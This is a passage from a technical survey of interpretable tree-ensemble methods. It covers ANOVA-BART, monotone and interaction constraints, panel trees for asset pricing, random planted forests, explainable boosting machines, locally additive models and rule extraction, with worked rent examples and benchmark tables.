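$$T(x) = \beta\prod_{j\in S}\left(\mathbf{1}[x_j\le s_j] - \frac{\text{share of cases with } x_j \le s_j}{\text{share of cases with } x_j > s_j}\,\mathbf{1}[x_j>s_j]\right).$$

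If three quarters of flats have at most 80 m², a tree for area adds $\beta$ for these flats and subtracts $3\beta$ for the rest, so it averages to zero. The effects therefore need no purification after fitting. In the three-tree ensemble, the purified pair effect was +1 where the two variables matched and −1 elsewhere, which a single tree of this kind represents exactly.

These averages use each variable's own distribution, so they don't account for correlations. If 40% of cases were in each matching cell and 10% in each of the others, ANOVA-BART's pair effects for the same predictions would still be +1 and −1, while the hierarchical rule would give +0.4 and −1.6.

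The prior makes larger sets of variables less likely. With the settings of the usual depth prior, it assigns 76% of trees to main effects, 21% to pair effects and 2.4% to three-way effects. The analyst doesn't have to set a maximum interaction order, and the algorithm also chooses the number of trees.

Park and colleagues first simulated 1,000 cases in which five variables affected the outcome, two of them through an interaction. When the number of recorded variables increased from 10 to 100, ANOVA-BART's prediction error rose from 1.19 to 1.28 and BART's from 1.17 to 1.30. The error of a neural additive model, which sums a separate neural network for each main effect or pair effect, rose from 1.21 to 1.78.

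They then used seven real data sets, with results averaged over five random divisions into training and test cases. The first four rows show prediction errors, where lower is better, and the last three show AUCs, where higher is better:

| Data set | Cases | Variables | ANOVA-BART | BART | Neural model, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 506 | 13 | 3.45 | 4.07 | 3.83 |
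| Abalone | 4,177 | 8 | 2.11 | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| Servo | 167 | 4 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Car mileage | 392 | 7 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 30 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.988 |
| Customer churn | 7,043 | 20 | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.848 |
| Madelon | 2,600 | 500 | 0.866 | 0.765 | 0.644 |

ANOVA-BART is easier to read than BART and was also more accurate on all seven, although most of the differences are small compared with the variation between test sets.

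The Servo and Madelon rows show how a false assumption can hurt accuracy. The neural model allows no interactions beyond pairs, and Park and colleagues blame this for its poor results on both datasets. In ANOVA-BART, the most important effect for Madelon involves three variables. The neural model's curves and heatmaps alone would have given a reader no reason to suspect this, but comparing its accuracy with BART's would have revealed that something was missing.

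ANOVA-BART's curves were also more stable than the neural model's. When Park and colleagues refitted both methods to resampled data, ANOVA-BART's instability scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.52 and the neural model's from 0.56 to 0.77, where 0 means the refitted curves are identical. Scores near 0.5 still mean the curves vary a lot. ANOVA-BART's theoretical guarantees assume a fixed number of variables. Park and colleagues also want a faster sampling algorithm for large data sets.

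BART's prior favors small trees, which is also an assumption. *An interpretable semiparametric Bayesian machine learning model for high-dimensional circulating epigenetic signatures* (2026) simulated only relations made of trees of depth one and two, on the grounds that ensembles with the default prior would poorly approximate relations made of deeper trees.

### Monotone constraints

A monotone constraint prevents the prediction from falling, or from rising, as one variable increases and the others stay fixed. Boosting programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM enforce it while growing each tree. If predicted rent must not fall as area increases, the program rejects any split on area that gives the larger flats a lower value.

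That isn't enough, because later splits on distance could still give some small flats higher predictions than comparable large ones. Suppose a split on area gives small flats a value of 6 and large flats a value of 12. The program then keeps the values of all later leaves for small flats at or below the midpoint, 9, and those for large flats at or above it. If no tree's prediction falls as area increases, the sum of the trees' predictions doesn't fall either.

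A monotonicity constraint can replace a difficult computation. With a constraint on income, a lender can be certain that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, whatever the depth and number of trees. If every variable is constrained, sufficient reasons are also easy to check, because it takes only one run of the model with each unfixed input set to its worst value. The same check is coNP-complete for unconstrained ensembles.

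Suppose, however, that the constraint is false. The analyst requires rents to fall with age, but they actually follow a smooth U-shaped curve, lowest in 50-year-old buildings and 200 euros higher in new and 100-year-old ones. If all ages up to 100 are equally common, the best-fitting curve that never rises follows the true one until 25 years, where rents are 50 euros above their minimum, then stays flat. A reader would conclude that age stops mattering after 25 years.

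This mistake may barely change the overall error. If everything else that affects rents has a standard deviation of 200 euros and the model can't predict it, the false constraint raises the mean squared error by less than 6%. Comparing errors by building age is a better check. For flats in buildings over 90 years old, the predictions would be about 113 euros too low on average.

Correlated inputs can hide even that error. If old buildings have high ceilings and the data include ceiling height, the trees can use ceiling height to make up the rent missing from the predictions. The predictions may then be accurate for every age group, but a reader would think that tenants are paying for the ceilings.

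### Lists of permitted interactions

An analyst can also list groups of variables that may interact. The program then allows variables on the same path only if they share a group. With ten variables and three separate pairs, ten curves and three heatmaps can show the whole model, even if the trees are deep.

If the list of allowed interactions omits a real one, the model can get the effects wrong. In the three-leaf rent tree, a location near the centre adds 300 euros, but only for large flats. If area and distance are not allowed to interact, the best additive model adds 150 euros for every flat near the centre, which is too little for large flats and too much for small ones.

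An analyst can look for patterns that the restrictions forbid by fitting a second, unrestricted ensemble to the restricted model's errors. If the second ensemble predicts those errors on new cases, the restricted model has missed something, and the second ensemble's functional decomposition can help identify it. This test also works for monotone constraints. It may miss an interaction that the restricted model has approximated with proxies, such as the number of rooms instead of area.

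### Trees built on financial theory

An assumption can also come from the theory of a field. In finance, the mix of assets with the highest Sharpe ratio is important because, in theory, it determines the expected returns of all other assets. Cong, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Growing the Efficient Frontier on Panel Trees*, therefore grow trees that look for this mix instead of predicting each stock's return. They call them panel trees because the data are a panel, with many stocks observed over many months. Each leaf contains a portfolio, and the tree grows as follows:

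1. A candidate split compares one of 61 company characteristics with one of four cutoffs. It divides a group of stocks by the same rule in every month.
2. The stocks in each new group form a portfolio, weighted by the companies' market value.
3. The algorithm computes the best mix of *all* current portfolios, including those that the split doesn't affect, and the Sharpe ratio of this mix.
4. It keeps the split with the highest ratio, then repeats the search until the tree has ten leaves.

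CART chooses each split using only the cases in the group being split, so its choices are based on fewer cases as the tree grows.

The tree for American stocks from 1981 to 2020 has depth four. It first splits on how far a company's latest earnings exceeded expectations, then splits both groups on trading volume. Thinly traded stocks had higher returns than the rest among companies with better earnings surprises, but lower returns among the other companies. A financial economist can ask whether this interaction makes sense, which is hard to do with 500 trees.

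To test the trees on new data, Cong and colleagues fitted them to one half of the period and applied them to the other. They also tried boosting, where each further tree adds to the mix from the earlier ones. The Sharpe ratios are annual:

| Fitted to | Tested on | Trees | Ratio when fitted | Ratio when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–2000 | 2001–2020 | 1 | 7.13 | 3.23 |
| 1981–2000 | 2001–2020 | 20 | 38.01 | 3.13 |
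| 2001–2020 | 1981–2000 | 1 | 5.83 | 4.35 |
| 2001–2020 | 1981–2000 | 20 | 26.57 | 3.88 |

The other 19 trees greatly improved the fit but did not help on new data, so the most readable version was also the best of these. Cong and colleagues did better with a less restricted model, a forest of panel trees each grown from ten random characteristics. Its ratio for 2001–2020 was about 4.0 with 2,400 portfolios and 4.5 with 24,000. The comparison with the single tree isn't quite fair, because the forest's weights came from a moving 20-year window, but it suggests that keeping the model readable did reduce performance here.

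Using a single tree assumes that the same grouping suits every month. When Cong and colleagues fitted separate trees to months of high and low inflation, the low-inflation tree first split on earnings surprises and the high-inflation tree on cash flow relative to price. They divided the months in this way using each of ten economic variables, and the two trees together had a higher Sharpe ratio than the single tree's 6.37 for all 40 years in only one case. The assumption therefore seems to reduce performance little, although the single tree doesn't show which characteristics matter when.

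A panel tree can also look as tidy as a correct one but be misleading if the data lack characteristics that drive returns. When Cong and colleagues withheld some of these characteristics in simulations, the trees split more often on useless or redundant ones.

In *Forest through the Trees*, Bryzgalova, Pelger and Zhu (2019) use similar theory to choose among portfolios from many trees. They take three characteristics at a time from a set of ten, always including company size, and build every tree of depth four that splits each group at its median. Each set of three gives 81 trees with 1,296 final groups. A penalised search for the mix with the highest Sharpe ratio then keeps only a few groups, which may come from any level of the trees.

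Ten portfolios based on size, investment and profitability had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.65 in 1994–2016, a period not used for fitting. Using forty portfolios raised the ratio only to 0.69. The standard method, which sorts stocks on all three characteristics at once, reached 0.51 with 32 portfolios and 0.53 with 64. The ten portfolios are also easy to describe. For example, one holds the smaller half, by market value, of the eighth of companies that invest most.

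Theory can also enter through the inputs. In *Factor-Augmented Tree Ensembles*, Pellegrino (2021) first estimates the American business cycle from nine economic indicators, using a model compatible with standard relationships between unemployment, consumption and inflation. Trees then split on this estimate to predict share price volatility. The estimate was a strong predictor, especially for small companies. A split on the state of the economy is easier to discuss than splits on nine separate series, but its meaning depends on whether the first model measured the cycle correctly.

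### Forests of linear equations

Many applied researchers want to know how much an outcome changes with one variable and whether this differs between cases. Masini and Medeiros (2025), in *Balancing Flexibility and Interpretability*, assume a linear equation whose coefficients depend on other variables:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] = X^{\mathsf T}\beta(Z).$$

For rents, $X$ could be a constant and the area, and $Z$ the distance and the age of the building. The price per square metre then depends on the flat's distance and building age. The trees split only on $Z$, and each leaf contains a small linear regression instead of an average. For each tree, the algorithm draws a random subsample and uses half of it to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the coefficients. It then averages the coefficients over all trees.

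The area effect is a straight line for every flat, so a reader doesn't have to check its shape. But a forest estimates the slope. If the slope depends on distance alone, one curve shows it, and if it depends on distance and age, a heatmap does. With five variables in $Z$, the forest can be as hard to read as any other. In simulations with one to five such variables, the method worked fairly well with as few as 250 cases, but became slightly less accurate as the number of variables grew.

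Masini and Medeiros also provide tests of whether the coefficients vary at all. One of them compares the squared errors of an ordinary regression, $\text{RSS}_0$, with those of the forest, $\text{RSS}$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{n}{2}\log\frac{\text{RSS}_0}{\text{RSS}}.$$

A more flexible model nearly always fits better, so the test compares $\Lambda$ with the values it would usually take if the coefficients were constant.

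These tests assume a straight-line relation, so a curved one can produce misleading results. Suppose rent is 500 euros plus a tenth of the squared area, regardless of location. Flats near the centre have 30 to 50 m², and those farther out have 80 to 100 m². A straight line through the first group rises by about 8 euros per square metre, and one through the second by about 18. The forest would split on distance, the test would indicate that the slope varies, and a reader would conclude that an extra square metre adds more than twice as much to the rent outside the centre. An ordinary forest with both area and distance as inputs could predict these rents from area alone, but if no flats of the same size exist in both places, the data can't show whether the relation is curved or the slope depends on distance.

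## Forest designs that limit interactions

A list of permitted interactions helps only an analyst who already knows which variables interact. With random planted forests, explainable boosting machines and boosting with depth-two trees, the analyst only sets the highest interaction order, usually two, and the algorithm searches for the effects. All three produce models that can be shown in full as curves and heatmaps, but they differ greatly in how well they handle large numbers of variables.

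### Random planted forests

Hiabu, Mammen and Meyer (2023), in *Random Planted Forest*, replace each tree of a random forest with a family of trees that grow together. Every tree in a family belongs to one effect, such as area, or area and distance together. The family grows like this:

1. It starts with a single leaf, the root, which contains all cases. The residuals are the outcomes themselves.
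2. The algorithm compares possible splits of all existing leaves, including the root, and picks the one that most reduces the squared residuals.
3. If the leaf's tree already uses the splitting variable, two new leaves replace the old one, as in an ordinary tree.
4. If the tree doesn't use that variable yet, the old leaf stays where it is, and the two new leaves go into the tree for the larger set of variables. The algorithm skips such a split if the larger set would exceed the maximum interaction order.
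5. Each side of the split adds the average residual of its cases to the prediction. The algorithm updates the residuals and repeats the search for a set number of splits.

For the six flats, the root first splits on area at 60 m², which starts a tree for area with the values 6 and 12. Two possible next splits then tie, because both reduce the squared error from 8 to 2. One splits the root on distance at 3.5 km and starts a tree for distance, which adds 1 for nearer flats and subtracts 1 for the rest. The family then predicts the same rents as the boosted model. The other splits the leaf for large flats at 2.5 km and starts a pair tree, which adds 2 for large flats near the centre and subtracts 1 for large flats farther out. The family then predicts the same rents as the three-leaf tree. A planted family can therefore represent an additive relation or a chain of conditions, and with more than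 six flats one of them would usually fit the data better.

Keeping the old leaf also lets later splits use more data. Suppose ten yes-or-no features each change the rent by a fixed amount, and there are 1,000 flats. A planted family can split the root ten times, once for each feature, using all 1,000 flats each time. The resulting leaves have about 500 flats each. An ordinary tree has to test all ten features on every path, which leaves about one flat per leaf.

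The algorithm builds a forest by growing many families on different random samples of the cases and averaging their predictions. When it searches for a split, it considers only a random share of the possible splits and a few random cut points per leaf. In simulations by Hiabu and colleagues, 50 families were enough, and the number of splits per family mattered most.

The random cut points also help to fit smooth curves, since averaging many step functions with steps in different places gives a nearly smooth curve. For purely additive relations with smooth curves, the error of an idealised version of the algorithm shrinks at the rate $n^{-2/5}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. This is the best possible rate apart from a logarithmic factor. The squared error shrinks at the rate $n^{-4/5}$, so halving it takes about 2.4 times as many cases. The first version of the paper, from 2020, proved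 this for additive forests, and the 2023 revision also covers pair effects. However, the idealised algorithm chooses its cuts without using the outcomes, whereas the practical one uses them.

### Simulations with few relevant variables

Hiabu and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 500 cases, noise with a variance of 1, and correlations of about 0.3 between the variables. The table shows the first version's results for 30 recorded variables, of which only two or three matter. The figures are mean squared distances from the true relation, averaged over 100 simulations. The last two columns leave out methods that can't represent interactions.

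| Method | Two smooth curves | Two curves with jumps | Curves and pair effects | Pair effects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted forest, no interactions | 0.088 | 0.128 | | |
| Planted forest, up to pairs | 0.128 | 0.191 | 0.313 | 0.732 |
| Planted forest, no limit | 0.139 | 0.206 | 0.320 | 0.576 |
| XGBoost, depth 1 | 0.150 | 0.294 | | |
| XGBoost, depth 2 to 4 | 0.164 | 0.228 | 0.366 | 0.604 |
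| Additive model with splines | 0.058 | 0.375 | | |
| Explainable boosting machine, no pairs | 0.681 | 0.566 | | |
| Random forest | 0.428 | 0.499 | 1.317 | 1.735 |

The spline model, which fits smooth curves, performed best when the true curves were smooth but did poorly when they had jumps. Planted forests performed best in the other three settings. Ordinary random forests did far worse than the best method whenever there were interactions.

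Limiting interactions to the order present in the true function usually helped. When the true function was additive and smooth, allowing interactions of any order raised the planted forest's error by 58%. XGBoost was an exception when the true function had jumps. Its depth-one trees did worse than deeper ones there, even though the function had no interactions.

In the last column, limiting the planted forest to pairs hurt, even though the true relation contains only pairs. The likely reason is that neither variable of a pair looks useful by itself, so the family often splits on an irrelevant variable first. With a limit of two, that variable takes up one of the two places, and the tree can no longer include both relevant variables. Without a limit, the tree can still add them. Ordinary greedy trees have the same weakness with such relations.

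Planted forests also lose much of their advantage when many variables matter. With ten variables that each had a smooth effect on the outcome, the additive planted forest had an error of 0.353, compared with 0.375 for depth-one XGBoost and 0.118 for the spline model. When neighbouring variables also interacted, XGBoost was the most accurate.

For most methods, Hiabu and colleagues chose the settings that came closest to the true relation in separate simulations, which nobody can do with real data. Choosing them by cross-validation raised the errors of XGBoost and planted forests by 8% to 31%. The 2023 revision adds a comparison with BART, which was competitive in every case but doesn't divide its predictions into effects.

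### From a planted forest to a set of pictures

Each split in a family starts at most one new tree, so a family with 50 splits has at most 50 effects, whether the data record 30 variables or 5,500. But different families split on different irrelevant variables. Two hundred such families could contain up to 10,000 effects between them, which would be no easier to read than an ordinary forest.

The current software deals with this after growing the forest. *Package 'randomPlantedForest'* (Meyer, Hiabu and colleagues, 2026) documents a version from November 2026 that, by default, grows 200 families with interactions of up to three variables. The software then computes how much each effect varies relative to the forest's predictions and drops the effects that fall below a threshold. To choose the threshold, it tests each family on the cases left out of that family's sample. It takes the highest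 threshold whose error is within one standard error of the lowest error, accepting slightly more error to leave fewer pictures.

For each three-way effect, the software keeps two of the variables at full resolution, divides the third into at most ten intervals, and averages the effect within each interval. A reader then needs at most ten heatmaps per effect. The model also uses the averaged effect for its predictions, so the heatmaps show exactly what it computes. According to the documentation, allowing three-way interactions is often more accurate than stopping at pairs, and effects of more than three variables rarely meet the threshold. The documentation includes no benchmark figures for either claim.

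To keep the search fast, the software by default considers at most 50 candidate splits at a time. With 5,500 phone variables, the first search would cover fewer than 1% of them, so a relevant variable would usually be missing and a proxy could take its place. The software makes rejected candidates less likely to come up again, which helps it work through the rest, but proxies can still enter the forest. The effects follow the interventional rule, so when variables are strongly correlated, the effects depend partly on combinations of inputs that rarely occur.

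### Explainable boosting machines

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) has the same final form, a sum of curves and heatmaps, but gives every variable a turn:

1. The algorithm starts from the average outcome and computes the residuals.
2. It fits a small tree that uses only the first variable, adds a tiny fraction of it to the model and updates the residuals. It then does the same for the next variable, and so on through the list.
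3. It repeats this rotation many times, then adds up all the trees for each variable to get one curve.
4. It ranks pairs of variables by how much each would reduce the remaining error, and keeps as many as the analyst allows.
5. It fits small trees on the chosen pairs to the remaining residuals.

The analyst chooses how many pairs of variables get a heatmap, but every variable gets a curve. With 295 variables and ten pairs, a reader has 305 plots to look at, which takes about 51 minutes at ten seconds each. If only three variables matter, the other 292 curves show chance patterns or proxies.

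Correlated variables also share their effects. If the data contain two copies of floor area, the model fits the same residuals with each copy in turn, so each curve shows about half of the effect. A reader who looks at only one curve would underestimate how much floor area matters.

### How sure the curves are

A bump in an EBM's curve may be real or just sampling noise. The usual check is to refit the model to many resampled data sets, which takes a long time. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) changes the algorithm so that it can compute confidence intervals from a single fit.

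Their main change is to average the trees instead of adding them up. If $t_b$ is the tree for a variable in round $b$ and $\lambda$ the learning rate, the curve becomes

$$f_b = \frac{b-1}{b}\,f_{b-1} + \frac{\lambda}{b}\,t_b.$$

This average converges over the rounds, but to too small a value. Each tree fits what the model leaves unexplained, so for an outcome $y$ that the trees can fit closely, the average $f$ stops changing when $f = \lambda(y-f)$, or $f = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,y$. This is half the true effect when $\lambda = 1$. The algorithm therefore multiplies the result by $(1+\lambda)/\lambda$.

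In the limit, each point on the curve is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the weights, after rescaling, are $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

$$1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{r_1^2+\dots+r_n^2}.$$

Suppose the curve's value at 80 m² were the average of 100 flats, and the noise had a standard deviation of 200 euros. Each weight would be 0.01, the square root of the sum of the squared weights would be 0.1, and the interval would extend about 39 euros either way. EBMs group the values of each variable into at most a few hundred bins, so the time to compute an interval doesn't grow with the number of cases.

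One version of the method requires nearly unrelated variables. Fang and colleagues also offer a variant with a weaker assumption, which fits each new tree to what the *other* variables' curves leave unexplained and needs no rescaling. They tested this variant on 1,000 simulated cases with additive relations, against an ordinary EBM refitted 250 times:

| Variables | Method | Prediction error | Outcomes inside the 95% intervals (%) | Average width | Seconds |
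|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Refitted EBM | 0.514 | 29 | 0.39 | 26 |
| 5 | New variant | 0.661 | 95 | 2.61 | 3 |
| 20 | Refitted EBM | 0.583 | 51 | 0.80 | 43 |
| 20 | New variant | 1.004 | 95 | 3.90 | 12 |

The new intervals contain the right share of values, but this comparison is probably biased in their favor. They are about four times as wide as the prediction error, as expected for intervals that cover single outcomes, including noise. Intervals from refitting should be narrower because refitting measures only how much the model's average prediction would change. The new variant also predicts less accurately than the ordinary EBM, with an error 72% higher at 20 variables.

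On real data with around 100 variables, the variant did better. On three of four data sets, its prediction error was within about 4% of the ordinary EBM's, and it trained in 4 to 18 seconds instead of 53 to 197. On the fourth, about the computer game Dota 2, the ordinary EBM's reported error was less than a tenth of the variant's.

The intervals also assume that the true relation is additive. If area matters more near the centre, a narrow band around a single curve for area shows only that the average effect is well measured. Fang and colleagues expect adding isolated pair effects to be straightforward, but pairs that share a variable would need further theory.

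### Choosing the pairs

An EBM's heatmaps depend on how feature pairs are ranked, and the standard ranking method, FAST, uses a simple greedy rule. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead gets suggestions from a tabular foundation model, a large neural network that has learned from many data sets how to predict from tables in general. The paper mainly uses TabPFN, which was trained only on artificial tables. TabPFN takes the cases of a new table as input and predicts without further training.

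Their method, TabDistill, has three steps:

1. It gives the data set to TabPFN.
2. For each case, an explanation algorithm hides different combinations of the inputs and watches how TabPFN's prediction changes. From this it finds sets of two or three inputs whose joint effect is more than the sum of their separate effects.
3. It counts how often each set occurs across all cases and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM.

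TabPFN plays no part in the final model, so a reader doesn't have to understand or trust it. If it suggests a useless pair, the only harm is an uninformative heatmap.

Jia and colleagues tested this on 79 data sets with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten variables, allowing one to eight interactions. They ranked nine ways of choosing interactions by the accuracy of the resulting EBMs. TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 on regression tasks and 3.1 on classification tasks, compared with 4.6 and 3.8 for FAST. Ranks don't measure how much accuracy improved. Jia and colleagues also note that the choice of method matters less as the number of interactions grows.

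TabDistill's choices were also more stable than FAST's. When Jia and colleagues selected eight interactions using 200 samples instead of 500, TabDistill kept 82% of its original choices and FAST kept only 55%, so nearly half of FAST's heatmaps would have shown different interactions. A heatmap doesn't prove that its variables interact, and variables without one may still interact.

Nine variables have only 36 possible pairs, so these data sets don't test the method where it would help most. With hundreds of variables, a bad ranking could easily miss the few pairs that matter. TabPFN's second version accepts up to 500 variables and version 2.5 up to 2,000, so the analyst would have to remove some of the 5,500 phone variables before using either.

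### Boosting with depth-two trees

Ordinary boosting with trees limited to a depth of two needs no special software and produces a model of the same form as an EBM. Unlike an EBM, it doesn't rotate through the variables. Each new tree uses whichever variables reduce the error most, and the algorithm fits curves and pair effects at the same time. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the bank Wells Fargo, compared the two methods on simulated and real data and report that depth-two boosting can be more accurate and easier to interpret. They attribute the better accuracy to the greedy choice of effects.

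The simulations by Hiabu and colleagues make it possible to check this explanation for models without pairs. Depth-one XGBoost and their EBM both add up one curve per variable, so the main difference is how they choose the next variable. These are the errors when only two variables matter and their curves are smooth:

| Recorded variables | XGBoost, greedy choice | EBM, rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.175 |
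| 10 | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| 30 | 0.150 | 0.681 |

Going from 4 to 30 variables raises the greedy method's error by about half and nearly quadruples the EBM's. With 30 variables, 28 of the 30 trees in each EBM rotation use an irrelevant variable and fit a little noise. The real gap may be smaller, because the EBM package then available in R didn't support regression and Hiabu and colleagues had to adapt its code. The EBM was also less accurate when all ten variables mattered, with an error of 0.565 compared with 0.375 for the greedy method.

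Greedy boosting with depth-two trees gives the analyst less control over the number of heatmaps than an EBM does, because the trees may use any pair of features that reduces the error. In an EBM, the analyst sets the number of pairs. Yang and colleagues suggest removing trivial effects after fitting to keep the depth-two model small.

A model built from shallow trees also needs more of them. A hundred trees of depth two have at most 400 leaves, while a hundred of depth five have up to 3,200, so Yang and colleagues advise more boosting rounds when the depth is small. The extra rounds lengthen training but don't increase the number of possible plots.

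### Models that are additive within regions

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) relaxes the limit differently. Its conditionally additive local models (CALMs) have one plot for each variable and no heatmaps. A plot may contain several curves, each for a different group of cases.

In a CALM of hourly bicycle rentals, the plot for the hour of the day has one curve for working days, with peaks at the morning and evening commute, and another for days off, with a broad peak around midday. An additive model would average the two into one curve. The EBM-style model in the same comparison needs a curve and seven heatmaps to show the hour's full effect. The CALM's prediction error is 83% of the way from the additive model's error to the EBM-style model's.

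The training works as follows:

1. The algorithm fits an accurate black-box model, by default boosted trees.
2. For each variable, it traces how the black box's prediction changes with that variable for every case separately. If the lines for different cases are parallel, the variable doesn't interact with anything. For the variables whose lines differ most, a small tree divides the cases into groups with nearly parallel lines. These trees are at most two questions deep in the experiments, so a variable has at most four curves.
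3. The algorithm keeps a tree only if it lets a sum of curves reproduce at least another 1% of the variance of the black box's predictions. This avoids showing an interaction twice, since the hour could split on the working day and the working day on the hour.
4. It sets the black box aside and fits all the curves to the original data by boosting.

Two questions about other variables can raise the interaction order to three. For example, the hour can have a separate curve for working days in the second year of the data, which a heatmap of two variables could not show.

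The rule for the six flats is easy to read in this form. The plot for distance has a horizontal line for small flats, which shows that distance doesn't matter for them, and a line that falls from +2 to −1 for large ones. The curve for area rises from 6 to 12. In the functional decomposition, a reader has to notice that two effects cancel to see that distance doesn't matter for small flats.

But the area curve no longer shows the full effect of area. If a flat near the centre grows from 50 to 70 m², the area curve rises by 6, and the flat also moves to the other distance curve, which adds 2. The predicted rent therefore rises by 8, from 6 to 14, while for a flat farther out it rises by only 5. CALM plots mark these jumps with a dotted line where another variable's curves switch, and an arrow shows whether the jump goes up or down. A reader who misses the line will misjudge the effect of extending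 a flat across the threshold.

On 24 real data sets, CALMs were never less accurate than an additive baseline, and they matched or beat the EBM with pairs on more than half. They needed only about eight more curves than an additive model. Their accuracy depends partly on the black box, because the algorithm can't find an interaction that the black box missed. The algorithm's default method of tracing the lines uses combinations of inputs that may not exist, so the paper recommends a different method for strongly correlated variables. CALMs don't reduce the number of variables, so a model with 295 variables still has 295 plots.

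### What the limit costs in accuracy

On small tables, a limited model can predict better than unrestricted boosting. Jia and colleagues ranked six kinds of model by their mean absolute error on regression tasks from PMLB, a public collection of data sets. Lower ranks are better:

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four interactions chosen by TabDistill | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
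| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| Additive splines with the same four interactions | 4.65 |
| Single decision tree | 4.78 |

This EBM uses at most nine variables and needs nine curves and four interaction plots, yet it outranks a model with no such limit. The spline model allows the same interactions but ranks behind even linear regression, so how an algorithm fits the effects can matter more than which effects it allows.

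Because TabPFN ranked first, an analyst should compare a readable model with it and not only with XGBoost. An EBM that matches XGBoost could still be less accurate than TabPFN on the same data, so the match doesn't establish that limiting interactions leaves accuracy unchanged. The ranks don't show how large the difference is, and with noisy outcomes it could be too small to matter.

Fang and colleagues compared methods on three public data sets, about wine quality, obesity and air quality, and gave each method 100 rounds of tuning. Both the standard EBM and their own version predicted clearly worse than random forests and gradient boosting, though better than a linear model. They attribute the lower accuracy to higher-order interactions in the data. Their version contains only single-variable curves, so adding pair effects might recover some of the lost accuracy.

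The results of such comparisons depend on tuning. Fang and colleagues ran the methods without early stopping on a small diabetes data set and on simulated data with a simple wave. Gradient boosting soon overfitted, while both additive methods stayed accurate and did best. An analyst without the time or data for careful tuning may therefore lose no accuracy by using the restricted model.

Limiting interactions reduces accuracy most when single variables and pairs predict the outcome poorly. The poker hands are an extreme case, since main effects reproduced almost none of the network's predictions. In the bicycle data, by contrast, one strong interaction between the hour and the type of day accounts for much of what an additive model misses, and a second curve is enough to show it.

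### Whether people read the plots correctly

Heatmaps are the main difficulty in reading an EBM's plots, because each pair effect belongs to two variables. To find out how the hour affects bicycle rentals, a reader has to take a value from the hour's curve, pick the right row or column in each heatmap that involves the hour, and add up the results.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* reports an experiment in which twenty-five people answered questions using both CALM plots and the heatmaps of a model with pair effects. They answered more accurately with the CALM plots. Since every participant used both formats, differences in skill between participants can't explain the result. The experiment also measured correct answers rather than people's own sense of how well they understood, which proved a poor guide in the heart-disease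 experiment.

The sample is small, and CALMs' designers ran the test themselves. But the result fits the earlier finding that format affects how well people read a model even when its logic is the same. An analyst with a depth-two ensemble can change how it is displayed without changing the model itself. If one variable of a pair has only two values, such as working day or day off, two curves show exactly the same effect as a heatmap, and most readers will probably find them easier to read.

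## Cutting a fitted forest down to a few rules

Planted forests, EBMs and depth-two boosting all limit the model's form before fitting. An analyst can also fit a large ensemble without that limit and then keep only a small part of it. This part is a new model, usually somewhat less accurate than the full ensemble.

### An ensemble as a weighted sum of rules

A tree's prediction is the value of one leaf, but it can also be built up step by step along the path. Meinshausen (2009), in *Forest Garrote*, turns every group that a tree forms into a rule, including groups that the tree later splits. The weight of a rule is the group's average outcome minus the average of the group it came from. For the three-leaf rent tree, this gives a starting value of 9 and four rules:

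- small flat: −3
- large flat: +3
- large flat near the centre: +2
- large flat farther out: −1

A large flat near the centre satisfies two of these rules, so its predicted rent is 9 + 3 + 2 = 14. If the analyst deletes the last two rules, the others still give reasonable predictions of 6 for small flats and 12 for large ones.

Five hundred full trees of depth six contain 63,000 such rules. In 2008 Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published RuleFit, which chooses among them by giving every rule $R_j$ a new weight $\beta_j$. Here $R_j(x)$ is 1 if case $x$ satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. The weights solve

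$$\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^n\Big(y_i-\sum_j \beta_j R_j(x_i)\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j|\beta_j|\le\lambda.$$

This is the lasso, a standard method for linear regression with many variables. The limit $\lambda$ on the total size of the weights usually makes most of them exactly zero, and the rules with zero weight drop out.

RuleFit treats every rule as separate, even though forests contain many near-copies. Meinshausen's example is a forest that predicts the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish. One rule adds 0.023 if the diameter is at least 0.537 and the shell weight is at least 0.135. Another adds 0.019 if the diameter meets the same threshold and the shell weight is at least 0.177. There are 32 rules that combine these two variables.

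The Forest Garrote therefore groups rules that use the same variables and push the prediction in the same directions. It multiplies each group by a factor of zero or more, choosing the factors to minimise the squared error while keeping their average at or below 1. Setting every factor to 1 gives back the original forest, so the new model fits the training data at least as well. It also predicted new cases more accurately than the forest on almost all of 15 data sets.

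The largest of these data sets records the activity of 4,088 genes in a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. The forest used 648 genes, RuleFit 67 and the Forest Garrote 45. With only 58 training samples, many of those 45 genes could be proxies for others. On data with few variables, there was often nothing to remove. For example, all three methods used all eight variables to predict the strength of concrete.

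### Shortening the rules

Ten rules with seven conditions each are still hard to read. Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, shortens each rule by testing its conditions one at a time. Suppose a rule with three conditions is wrong for 10% of the cases it covers:

1. Without the third condition, the error would double to 20%, so the condition stays.
2. Without the second, the error would be 10.4%. This is a relative increase of 4%, below the chosen threshold of 5%, so the condition goes.
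3. Without the first, the error would then rise to 30%, so it stays.

Deng's method allows a few more errors to make a rule shorter, whereas removing redundant conditions never changes the class. It also shortens each rule separately, although a condition may matter less once another rule covers the same cases.

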